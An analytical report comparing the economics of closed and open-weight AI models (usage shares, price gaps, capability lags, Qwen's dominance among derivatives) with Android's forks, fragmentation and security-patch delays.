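Price and test scores explain little of this loyalty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and without its reasoning mode it scored 60.4% on a coding test where Gemini scored 72.9%. Programmers on OpenRouter still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, had a stronger brand, or worked better with particular coding tools. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes a workshop where economists were surprised that old models kept so many users on a site where switching is so easy. Trying out a replacement may take more effort than it seems to.

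Larger companies are loyal in the same way. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had. Yet OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. A supplier can keep its customers and still lose share because the market is growing fast and companies add a second supplier, which gets much of their new spending.

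In June 2026, export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks, which gave a rare look at what customers do when they have to switch models. When it returned on 1 July, its daily volume on Vercel's service went back almost exactly to the old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Vercel concludes that the work returned without the earlier customers. That may be too strong, because Vercel counted teams, and a few returning heavy users could account for much of the volume.

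### The open models that people did not use

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines how often customers leave a closed model when an open one is cheaper and scores better on tests. If only price and test scores mattered, customers would always switch. Nagle and Yue collected daily usage and prices from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and matched each model with its scores on tests of science, coding and conversation.

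Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue, although they cost on average six times as much as open-weight models. Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition among inference providers. Customers could get GPT-5 only from OpenAI and Microsoft, while 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 and had to undercut one another.

The gap in ability was much smaller. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the open models people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. Open developers took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on this test in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half, and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Across several tests, they usually took three to six months.

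Some customers apparently paid more for a less capable model. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3 model beat GPT-4.1 on both science and coding and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue compared models with similar prices and scores and found that customers used open models 63% to 88% less than closed ones. They present this finding as descriptive because they could not control for brand, reliability and many other things customers care about.

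To estimate the possible saving, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a given test than each closed model in each week from June to August. Where they found one, they calculated what spending would have been if all the closed model's usage had moved to it. Total spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on how they chose among several suitable open models, with a median of 70.6%. Applying this median to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025 gives a saving of $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market and of the percentage give savings from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

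Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter carried only 0.3% to 1.06% of the market, so nearly all of the $24.8 billion is extrapolated. They call it a very strong assumption that the rest of the market behaves like OpenRouter. They think the true saving is probably larger, because people who choose a site built for switching should be more willing than most to try open models. Their data leave out chatbot subscriptions, models that people run on their own machines and models that companies have trained further.

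The market estimate looks too high. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* puts all enterprise spending on generative AI in 2025 at $37 billion, of which $19 billion went on applications. That leaves $18 billion for models and everything else, and 70.6% of $18 billion is under $13 billion. The two estimates may use different definitions of models and applications, but they are hard to reconcile.

It is also unclear how much of the sum is a real saving. Some customers may have chosen closed models for good reasons that tests don't measure, such as fewer invented facts, a supplier they could sue, or avoiding the work of rewriting prompts. Others were probably mistaken. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents would intercept their questions to a foreign model even if it ran on their own computers. The data cannot separate the good reasons from the mistakes. Customers could also have saved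 some of the money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model.

### What 69% of the tokens means

Demirer and colleagues find that open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as programmers took up xAI's closed coding model. But Nagle and Yue's figure for the same summer never exceeds 30%, and neither does the range in the introduction to Demirer and colleagues' own paper. Different decisions about how to count free requests, or which models to call open, could cause a gap this large, so any single percentage is uncertain.

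The large shift toward open-weight models came in 2026. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), a blog post from June, reports that they produced 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in the latest week, counting only the models named in OpenRouter's published rankings. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* uses OpenRouter's daily counts for the ten largest developers and shows that closed models led 60–40 in March, but open ones led 60–40 by mid-June. Mozilla found eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, among OpenRouter's top ten in August. All three findings are based on OpenRouter's records, so they don't independently confirm one another.

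Vercel's separate records show the same trend at a lower level, both in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and in the report a month later.

| When | Where | Open models' share of tokens | Their share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | under 4% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% |
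| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |
| Mid-2026 | OpenRouter, named models | 69% | no figure |

Open models have a smaller share of spending than of tokens because their tokens are cheaper. In July, they accounted for 36% of Vercel's tokens but 8.6% of spending, so the average closed token cost about six times as much as the average open one. Nagle and Yue's shares imply the same ratio a year earlier. If it also held on OpenRouter in mid-2026, open models' 69% of tokens would have accounted for about 27% of spending. Vercel's percentages are somewhat rough because it values each request at the list price and counts only four developers, all of which run their own models, as open.

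Free offers distort token counts further, because they add usage that nobody chose to pay for. Dataconomy reports that the volume of the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 on OpenRouter swelled when coding tools gave away access to it.

Neither share is a good measure of the whole market. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that in July 2026 the site was earning revenue at an annual rate of $140 million from a fee of about 5%, which means customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it. The analyst Azeem Azhar put all spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion in the year to June, according to Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, so OpenRouter probably handled less than 3% of the total. Most of the rest is chatbot subscriptions, applications and direct contracts with developers, where closed models may do much better.

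A lot of open-model use also happens outside OpenRouter. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, about five times OpenRouter's volume. Nobody knows how much people use open models on their own machines. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models, but open models reached a finished product 12 percentage points less often.

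### How far behind are open models?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago closed models had first reached open models' current scores. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The other estimates range from near parity to a lag of half a year.

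| Measure | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall test scores, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Artificial Analysis index, September 2026 | 3 points | Mozilla |
| Epoch's general index, September 2026 | 5 points (average 8 points, or about 4 months) | Mozilla |
| Length of task a model can finish | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Professional work, as graded by experts | 92 Elo points | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
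| Coding, research and other agent work | 4.8 and 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |

Some of the disagreement arises only because the sources use different units. If Epoch's average gap of 8 points takes four months to close, the frontier moves about two points a month, so September's 5-point gap equals roughly two and a half months. Mozilla's gap of 4.4 months means that closed models can finish tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can, because the length closed models can manage doubles every five and a half months. Elo ratings are built from head-to-head comparisons, and a lead of 92 points means that graders would prefer Claude Fable 5's work to Kimi K3's about 63 times in 100.

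The rest comes from the choice of task. K3 ranked first in building web pages and nearly tied with the best closed model at working in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. But on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. An average over many tests can hide a weakness that makes a model unsuitable for a particular job.

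Public tests probably overstate open models' abilities somewhat. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on well-known tests because they want customers to see them as close behind. These developers can buy practice tasks for coding cheaply once the American companies have finished with them. Accounting, law and medicine depend more on private data, and Lambert expects open models to struggle there. He still considers them strong, and thinks it would be naive to credit their results to test preparation alone.

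Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the tests they chose themselves.

They also claim that open developers catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. Open developers took 8.5 months to catch up after OpenAI's first reasoning model. After the first reliable agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Only the 4.8 months is close to half of 8.5, and the result depends on when one decides an era begins. Raschka's 93 days is almost exactly the 13 weeks that Nagle and Yue measured in early 2025. The tests differ, but the comparison gives no sign that the gap has shrunk or grown since then.

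### Three forecasts

Nathan Lambert predicted in his newsletter, Interconnects, in June 2026 that the market would split. He expects a few closed developers to sell the best models at high prices, similar to how a few companies dominate cloud computing, while many more firms build, adapt and run cheap open models. He thinks the open side will be worth more in total, but that its many firms will share the money and earn thin margins.

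On the expensive side, he argues that people who use coding agents all day will pay for the best one because it helps them get more done. He would pay $2,000 a month himself, and compares this to buying an iPhone to avoid the small annoyances of an Android phone. A closed developer can also design the model, its tools and the servers together, whereas an open model has to work on many companies' equipment. On the cheap side, a business finds a model that is good enough for one narrow task and keeps it because setting up another is expensive.

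Spending in 2026 fits this well. Anthropic accounted for 65% of spending on Vercel's service in July with 30% of the tokens, and its average price rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of everyone else within a month. An economic model in the Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* also supports the comparison, predicting that customers who gain little from AI will take the cheap open model, those who gain a lot will stay with the premium one, and closed developers will cut prices for the people in between. The likeness to Apple is incomplete, though, because Apple makes most of the profit from phones, while Vercel's figures show what customers would pay at list prices and leave out what it costs Anthropic to serve them.

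Lambert has pointed out the weakness in his own forecast. If coding agents become so good that further improvement hardly matters, closed developers will have to find new work that only their models can do, or rely on habit and existing relationships to keep their customers. His forecast holds only if closed developers can still charge more for coding after open models have matched the agents that people were happily paying for a year before.

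Others expect AI models to become a commodity, with prices close to the cost of running them. In 2023 a leaked Google memo warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting defence against competitors. The argument has become stronger since. Any company with enough chips can sell an open model, and Mozilla calculates that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier. If a three-month-old model is good enough for most work, few customers will pay six times as much for the newest.

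So far, even identical copies of an open model have not behaved quite like a commodity. When an inference provider on OpenRouter cuts its price by 10%, its use rises by only about 11%, according to Demirer and colleagues. The increase would probably be far larger if customers saw no difference between providers, especially since OpenRouter's software sends some requests to the cheapest. Some providers run the same model more than five times as fast as others. Open developers have also begun to charge more. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models on Vercel, and they accounted for nearly all the growth in open models' share of spending in July.

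The clearest sign of commoditisation would be a fall in the six-to-one price ratio while customers were still using the best closed models, because closed developers would be cutting prices to keep those customers. A rising share of tokens for open models would not be enough to show commoditisation, because Lambert also forecasts that.

The remaining forecast is that closed developers will pull ahead permanently because they use their best models to build the next ones. Suppose this makes a leader's research 25% faster than a follower's. In a year the leader does fifteen months of the follower's work, and a three-month lead becomes six. Its speed advantage may grow the following year. A leader could widen the gap further by keeping its best model to itself for a while, which would also make distillation harder. Lambert expects closed developers to wait longer than they do now before releasing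 their best models to outside programmers.

He nevertheless calls the idea of an unassailable lead overblown, and expects both open and closed developers to progress quickly. Followers can also use AI for research, and copying a method is usually quicker than discovering it. But published scores could miss the early stages of such a lead, because they cover only released models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing GPT-4 to release it. The forecast would gain support if the lag grew over several rounds of releases, on tests whose questions developers had never seen, and if it grew more when measured from the day a closed model finished training.

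## Does openness split a platform into incompatible versions?

When anyone may change a platform, an app that works on one company's version can fail on another's. Android developers call this fragmentation, and the word covers three separate problems:

- *Rival forks*: a company takes the published code and builds a competing system, usually with its own app store.
- *Version spread*: old and new releases of one system are in use at the same time, because many phones get updates late or never.
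- *Manufacturers' changes*: phone makers that stay with Google's Android alter its menus, camera software or battery settings.

Forks cost Google revenue. Version spread and manufacturers' changes mostly cost app developers time, since they have to test on many more phones.

### What became of the Android forks

*Exploiting and Defending Open Digital Platforms with Boundary Resources* (Karhu, Gustafsson and Lyytinen, 2018) examines five attempts to build a rival system on Android between 2007 and 2017. It cites one estimate that starting from Google's code saved a company at least $1 billion to $2 billion in initial development. But the code came without the Play Store, so each company needed another source of apps.

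| System | How it got apps | What happened by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Fire OS | Own store, plus copies of Google's programming interfaces | Tablets sold well; the phone did not |
| Xiaomi's MIUI | Chinese stores and services at home, a Google licence abroad | Succeeded in China; became a Google partner elsewhere |
| Nokia X | Own store, plus copies of Google's programming interfaces | Ended within a year |
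| CyanogenMod | Users installed Google's apps separately | The company failed; volunteers continued the code as LineageOS |
| Jolla's Sailfish | Own core, plus a substitute for the part of Android that runs apps | Sony adapted a phone to run it |

Amazon made the most persistent attempt to build a separate version of Android. It released its first Fire tablet in September 2011, with its own app store, and a year later made Microsoft's Bing the default search engine. Many Android apps rely on Google's software for routine jobs such as drawing a map. Amazon wrote replacements that accepted the same commands, so developers could move their apps to Fire OS with very little rewriting. It published its copy of the Google Maps interface in September 2012, but did not match Google's next version until December 2014.

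In March 2017 Amazon's store had 600,000 apps and Google's had 2.8 million. Amazon was nevertheless the world's third-largest tablet maker that November, with 10.9% of the market. A tablet for books and films needs fewer apps than a phone does, which may be why Amazon's tablets sold and its phone didn't.

Karhu and colleagues estimated that 15% to 25% of Android smartphones ran forks. Most of these phones were presumably in China, where government policy had already shut Google out. Phone makers there add their own stores, maps and notification services to the published code, and developers have to adapt any app that relies on Google's services.

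Huawei went much further than the five companies in the table. After the American sanctions of 2019, it could still use AOSP but not Google's services. The loss mattered mainly to its customers outside China. HarmonyOS truly split from Android in October 2024, when Huawei released the version without Android compatibility. Openness made the split easier, because Huawei could rely on Android's code while it built a replacement. But Huawei had been content with Google's Android for a decade before the sanctions forced it to leave.

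### What held most Android phones together

Google's compatibility standard, which phone makers have to meet to get the Play Store, lists what an Android device must be able to do. Samsung could therefore put its own TouchWiz design on top of Android, but its phones still had to give apps their location in the standard form. In September 2012, Acer, one of Google's partners, dropped a phone that ran Aliyun, Alibaba's unapproved fork of Android, after a warning from Google. Alibaba now wants Qwen to be the Android of AI.

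Compatibility tests do little to keep devices on the same version of Android. In April 2025, half a year after Android 15 reached Google's Pixel phones, Google's figures showed that only about 5% of Android devices ran it. Roughly three times as many still ran Android 11, which was released in 2020.

Google responded to Android's fragmentation by releasing Play Services, a library of its proprietary interfaces, in September 2012. Google updates the library directly, without waiting for the phone maker to issue a new version of Android. Developers can therefore use a new mapping function on a phone whose operating system is several years old.

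Play Services reduced version spread, but it also makes forks harder to sustain, because Google can add functions faster than a rival can copy them. Karhu and colleagues interpret the library partly as a defence against Amazon, since it came out ten days after Amazon's copy of the Maps interface. The timing is weak evidence, because such a library takes longer than ten days to write. The technology chief of one fork told them it was a clever defensive move, while some of the five executives who answered their poll saw Google's responses as normal management.

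Google had already begun to move functions out of the published code. In 2010, around the time of Xiaomi's fork, it stopped publishing the source code for new versions of several of its own apps, including search, music, calendar and camera. It did not update some of the published copies after May 2010. So Android stayed fairly uniform largely because Google kept parts of it closed.

### Many derivatives, few families

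Developers of open-weight models usually have no required tests or proprietary library, so one might expect their models to fragment badly, and at first sight they have. The model-sharing site Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in August 2026, according to a report that Constellation Research quotes. People added 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of the year, or about 40,000 in total.

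Yet most new derivatives come from very few original models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models released since ChatGPT and recorded which one each new derivative started from, excluding derivatives with five downloads or fewer. Three model families have in turn been the most common starting point.

| Family | Highest share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
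|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% (December 2023) | At most 4% |
| Meta's Llama | 44% (August 2024) | 11% |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 69% (February 2026) | 69% |

Qwen's share had been 1% in January 2024. The 69% may overstate its usual share, since Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier share of 40% or more from May 2025 onwards.

The field has many models but depends on a small number of families, because few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, while adapting a small one can take a few hours on a single good graphics card. People adapting a model also have good reason to choose a popular family, because others have already written the tools and instructions.

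Most derivatives also have few users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Of the site's 1.88 million models, about a million had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together they accounted for 2.4% of all downloads. About 200 models accounted for nearly half, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

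A derivative of an open-weight model can be useful even if few people use it, whereas a fork of Android, such as the failed Nokia X, is worth little unless other people write apps for it. A hospital, for example, might train a Qwen model on its own discharge letters and be the only user. That model would work without an app store or support from outside developers.

### Concentration fell and then rose

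The open models of 2021 were mostly American. Google, Meta and OpenAI had a combined 40% to 60% of downloads until late 2022, mainly for small models that sort or search text and images. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out with open weights, and hobbyists began to train and share versions in particular artistic styles. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half.

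Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen received 14% of downloads of models less than a year old. The records end that August and cover only the start of the rise, but the derivative shares reported by Lambert and Brand suggest that it continued for language models.

Longpre and colleagues also found a group of intermediaries that train no large models themselves. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, mostly convert other developers' models into formats that run well on ordinary computers. They accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Someone who runs Qwen at home may well be using a copy that one of these groups compressed, rather than Alibaba's original file.

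### What a download count measures

Lambert and Brand credit Qwen with 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, about twice Llama's 476 million. Qwen had passed Llama only in September 2025. These figures come from Hugging Face, which counts every request for a model's files as a download, so they can overstate or understate how much a model is used. A company's automatic tests may download the same small model hundreds of times a day, while a cloud provider may download a large one once, store it, and serve a million customers. The figures also exclude downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

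These errors favour developers of small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*. Six small Qwen 3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek led with 47% of downloads.

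Counting rules can change which model family ranks first. Longpre and colleagues count one download per user per day and leave out models more than a year old, because old software keeps fetching models that nobody uses. By that method, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and Qwen had 4.6%. Lambert and Brand put Qwen far ahead at the same date. Some of the difference between the two results may come from Qwen copies that Longpre and colleagues credit to the intermediaries, but repeated automatic downloads probably explain much of it.

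Later download totals are also hard to interpret. In August 2026, Alibaba announced 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that these came within six months, while *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026) describes them as a cumulative total across all platforms. Hugging Face's own figure for Alibaba in 2026 was 2.045 billion, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 derivatives of its models, about twice as many as Hugging Face counted.

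Qwen's lead is too large for these problems to account for all of it. Derivatives are better evidence than downloads because making one usually takes some work, although Lambert and Brand attribute an odd spike in June 2024 to spam. The figures support the claim that people who adapt small models usually start with Qwen, but they do not show that most work done with open models uses Qwen.

### Why apps break less often than on phones

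A phone app has to run on the phones its users own. If a tenth of them use an old version of Android, the developer must support that version or lose those users. An app that uses a language model doesn't have this problem, because its developer chooses the model and can keep using it for years.

Many customers keep using older models after newer ones come out. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed requests sent in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a mainly Chinese service that directs requests to inference providers. The original DeepSeek V3 and R1 still had more traffic than the newer V3.1 and V3.2, and customers kept using Qwen 2.5 after Qwen 3 came out. The use of several versions at once is therefore as common among models as among phones. It does much less harm among models, because one company's use of an old model does not add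 to the testing another company has to do.

Changing models is also easier than changing phone systems, because most inference providers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced. An app sends the name of a model, the conversation so far and a few settings, and gets text back in a standard form. Li and colleagues tested 18 providers and found that, on average, 12.2 of them offered a given model in OpenAI's format and only 3.6 offered it in Anthropic's, so an app written for Anthropic's format has fewer providers to choose from.

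Instructions to a model are written in ordinary language, so a request to summarise a contract in five points can be sent to Qwen, Llama or Kimi unchanged. An Android app that calls a missing function may crash, whereas a model that handles an instruction poorly still produces an answer, perhaps with four points or an invented clause. Apps that use models therefore fail less abruptly, but their developers may take longer to notice the errors.

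Some failures are still abrupt. Providers set different limits on how much text a model can take in at once, so a long contract may fit within one provider's limit but exceed another's. Li and colleagues also found that some providers reported success but returned nothing, so the app could not tell an error from an empty answer.

### Copies that share a name

Two inference providers can both advertise the same model and give answers of different quality. There are several ordinary reasons for this.

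*Compression* stores each weight with less precision. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight and 70 gigabytes at one byte, so a provider can run it on half as many chips. Each weight becomes slightly less accurate, and the errors can add up over a long calculation.

*Settings* affect which words the model produces. At each step, the model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The wrong temperature can make a good model's output repetitive or erratic.

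A *chat template* puts a conversation, including descriptions of any tools the model may use, into the exact layout used in the model's training. If the layout is wrong, the model may fail to use a tool or use it incorrectly.

A provider may also train the model further or add its own instructions and filters. Li and colleagues warn that a model's name therefore does not prove that a provider is running the published weights.

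Small differences between copies of a model matter most for agents. Suppose an agent needs 20 correct tool calls in a row to finish a job. If it uses a copy that gets each call right 99% of the time, it finishes 82% of its jobs. With a copy that gets each call right 97% of the time, it finishes 54%, even though the two copies would look almost the same on a test of single answers.

Users of Moonshot's Kimi model complained that it scored worse on tests than Moonshot had reported, and the company traced many of the complaints to wrong settings. It then compared its own service with those of other providers and found widespread differences, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The announcement doesn't give the other providers' scores, and Moonshot, which also sells access to Kimi, gains if customers distrust them.

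The providers were not always to blame. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a report from vLLM, whose software many providers use to run models, recommends using copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. A provider that ran the earlier files exactly as published could still have had trouble with tool calls.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that sold access to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The fastest produced text 12 times as quickly as the slowest, and the most expensive charged 3.3 times as much as the cheapest. Scores on a programming test ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the six services that used a compressed version of the model averaged 9 points lower than the others.

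These accuracy figures call for some caution. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a 9-point gap is fewer than three problems. Gao and colleagues give the largest gap on this test as 12.5 points in their text but 9.5 in their table. OpenAI published most of this model's weights in a four-bit format, so it is unclear why an eight-bit copy should do worse than the 16-bit copy that Gao and colleagues use as a reference. All three authors have ties to the company OpenMesh AI.

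*DiFR* (2025) describes a different kind of check that compares a provider's output with output from a reference copy of the model. Of four providers of Llama 3.1 8B, Groq stayed close to the reference, while Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Divergence can come from heavy compression or from a harmless difference in the chat template, so it is a reason for suspicion but not proof that the answers are worse.

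The evidence on speed and reliability is firmer. Li and colleagues found that most prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own, but the share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some providers to nearly 5% at others. Sending each DeepSeek V3.2 request to a suitable provider was about 90% faster on average than using DeepSeek directly. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which sells this kind of routing, and the team did not check whether the faster answers were equally good.

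### Can a model developer set a standard as Google did?

Moonshot's response to the faulty copies looks a lot like Android's compatibility tests. It published six checks that cover settings, reading text in images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models and plans a public ranking of their results.

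The main difference is that a phone maker that failed Google's tests could not get the Play Store, while a provider that fails Moonshot's can keep selling Kimi and will at worst appear low in a ranking. For now, the ranking will affect providers only if customers read it. Moonshot could make passing the tests a condition of its agreements with large sellers of Kimi K3, but smaller sellers don't need such an agreement.

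Alibaba has influence over other developers because it leads Qwen, the largest family of open-weight models. Anyone who adapts Qwen starts with the results of Alibaba's training choices, and the Open Source Initiative points out that such choices become the defaults for everyone downstream. Toolmakers also have good reason to support the most popular family first.

This influence probably depends on Alibaba continuing to publish good models. Qwen went from 1% of new derivatives to well over half in about two years, taking the lead from Llama, which had taken it from Mistral. Android's lead in phone sales has lasted far longer. Llama accounted for 37.4% of open-model use on OpenRouter in January 2025, but by August no Llama model was in the top ten. A newcomer can also gain a following quickly. OpenAI had published almost no language models for years before gpt-oss, yet by spring 2026 that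 small family had more monthly downloads than everything Mistral had released.

theCUBE Research argues that Qwen's position is more durable, because a developer can move from a small model to a very large one without leaving the family. But Lambert and Brand give the range of sizes as one reason for Llama's success too, and it did not save Llama. A better objection is that Meta did much to lose the lead itself. It released few models after Llama 4 and then launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. If Alibaba keeps releasing models at its present rate, a rival may find Qwen much harder to displace than Llama was.

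Even then, Alibaba would have nothing like the Play Store to withhold. If it stopped publishing Qwen models, people would probably keep using the ones they had and start new projects with another family. Llama's decline followed roughly this pattern. Customers of inference providers stopped using Llama within months, but people who adapt models were slower to switch, and about a tenth of new derivatives were still based on Llama in early 2026.

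## How long did security fixes take to reach phones?

Google can update Play Services by itself, but fixing a flaw in the operating system usually requires an update from the phone maker. The *patch delay* is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches a user's device. On Android it has typically been several weeks, and some phones never get the fix. During the delay, attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw, then attack phones that haven't received the fix.

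### One fix, from discovery to the phone

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in Android's Bluetooth code and reports it to Google on 3 March. The dates in this example are invented, but the steps follow Google's older system as described in Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025).

Google's security team confirms the flaw, rates its severity and finishes a patch on 10 April. Some flaws take much longer. If the flaw is in a component that another project develops, such as the Linux kernel, Google also has to bring in that project's fix.

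Google doesn't publish the patch straight away, because nearly every phone would still be vulnerable. It collects patches in a monthly *Android Security Bulletin* and sends phone and chip makers a private copy about 30 days before publishing it. By 10 April the private copy of May's bulletin has already gone out, so the Bluetooth patch has to wait for June's.

Phone makers depend on chip makers such as Qualcomm to fix flaws in their chips' drivers, the software that lets Android use the hardware. Each bulletin therefore has two *patch levels*. The first covers flaws in Android itself, and the second adds those in chips and other device-specific parts. A phone maker can release an update sooner by shipping only the fixes in the first level. Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo usually did this, according to *50 Shades of Support* by Acar, Tuncay and colleagues.

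The phone maker then merges the patches with its own changes to Android and tests the result. Acar and colleagues calculate that Samsung would need about 20,000 variations of each update to cover every combination of model, country and carrier. The carrier may run its own tests before it approves the update for phones sold under its brand. The update then usually goes out in batches, in case it has a fault, and the owner can put off installing it.

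In an American study, the manufacturer and carrier took a median of 24 days, and a median of another 11 days passed before the phone had the update. At that pace, if June's bulletin comes out on 1 June, the fix arrives on 6 July, 87 days after Google finished the patch. Researchers who start counting at the public bulletin would record only the last 35 days.

### Apple's shorter route

Apple designs the iPhone's main chip and sends each iOS update from its own servers to every supported model at once, so no other manufacturer has to adapt the fix. Apple also normally doesn't disclose a flaw until the update that repairs it is available. As a result, iPhones have almost none of the delay that manufacturers and carriers cause on Android.

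The owner still has to install the update. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software division, told a customer in 2022 that iPhones set to update automatically start doing so one to four weeks after a release, once Apple has received some feedback.

According to Apple, 68% of the iPhones that used the App Store on 21 January 2025 were running iOS 18, which had come out four months earlier. Among models introduced in the previous four years, the figure was 76%. Android 15 had reached only about 5% of Android devices half a year after its release.

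The difference in security is smaller than those percentages suggest, because phone makers also send fixes for older versions of Android. For example, one fix in the Android Open Source Project's April *Android Security Bulletin* (2026) covers Android 14, 15 and 16. A phone running a two-year-old version can still have the latest patches.

### What researchers measured

The main studies of Android's patch delay differ in what they timed. *Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) used announcements from the four largest American carriers. *The Android patch ecosystem* (Schlabs and Lell, 2020) examined firmware builds, the complete software packages that phone makers prepare for their models. Acar and colleagues (2024) collected manufacturers' update records, and *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) extended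 that work to more manufacturers.

| Study | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | About 1,900 announcements for 274 models, 2015–2019 | Median of 24 days from bulletin to release |
| Schlabs and Lell | About 17,000 firmware builds with patch levels from 2018 and 2019 | 90% of builds ready within 44 days in 2018 and 38 days in 2019 |
| Acar and colleagues | 367,000 records for 599 devices from four manufacturers, 2014–2023 | Samsung's average ranged from 25 to 62 days, depending on the support schedule |
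| Deng and colleagues | 567,000 records for 904 devices from six manufacturers, 2014–2024 | Timing differed notably by manufacturer, type of device and region |

The 44- and 38-day figures are the times within which 90% of builds were ready, while the 24-day figure is a median, the time within which half were, so they can't be compared directly. Schlabs and Lell also measured up to the date the manufacturer built the software, which is earlier than its release. More unusually, they found that some builds lacked patches that their stated patch level should have included. The average number of missing patches per build fell from 0.7 in 2018 to below 0.3 in 2019.

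Carriers can make a large difference to the delay. Jones and colleagues found that the median delay for the same Motorola models was 10 days on T-Mobile and 37 on AT&T. But Samsung phones locked to a carrier got updates about four days earlier than unlocked ones. Acar and colleagues found little difference worldwide. Samsung phones on monthly support waited an average of 29 days if they were carrier-branded and 26 if they were not. Both findings can be right if fast and slow carriers roughly cancel out in the worldwide average.

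Phone owners seem to cause little of the delay. Jones and colleagues used records from a social network's app to see when phones began running new software. The median phone appeared in the records with an update 11 days after the carrier announced it, and about 70% had it within two weeks. People opened the app only about once every six days, so some phones had updated earlier than the records show. Updates also go out in batches, which probably accounts for much of the remaining delay.

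Most exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, also take roughly two weeks to appear after the flaw becomes public. Jones and colleagues found no clear connection between how severe a flaw was and how quickly manufacturers responded.

A phone maker can have a short average delay and still support its phones poorly, because the average includes only updates that were released. Xiaomi's average was 32 days and Oppo's was 35, both shorter than Samsung's for phones on a quarterly schedule. But the average Xiaomi device in the records received only three security updates, and the average Oppo device eight. American carriers released updates for only about a third of the monthly bulletins that each model could have received.

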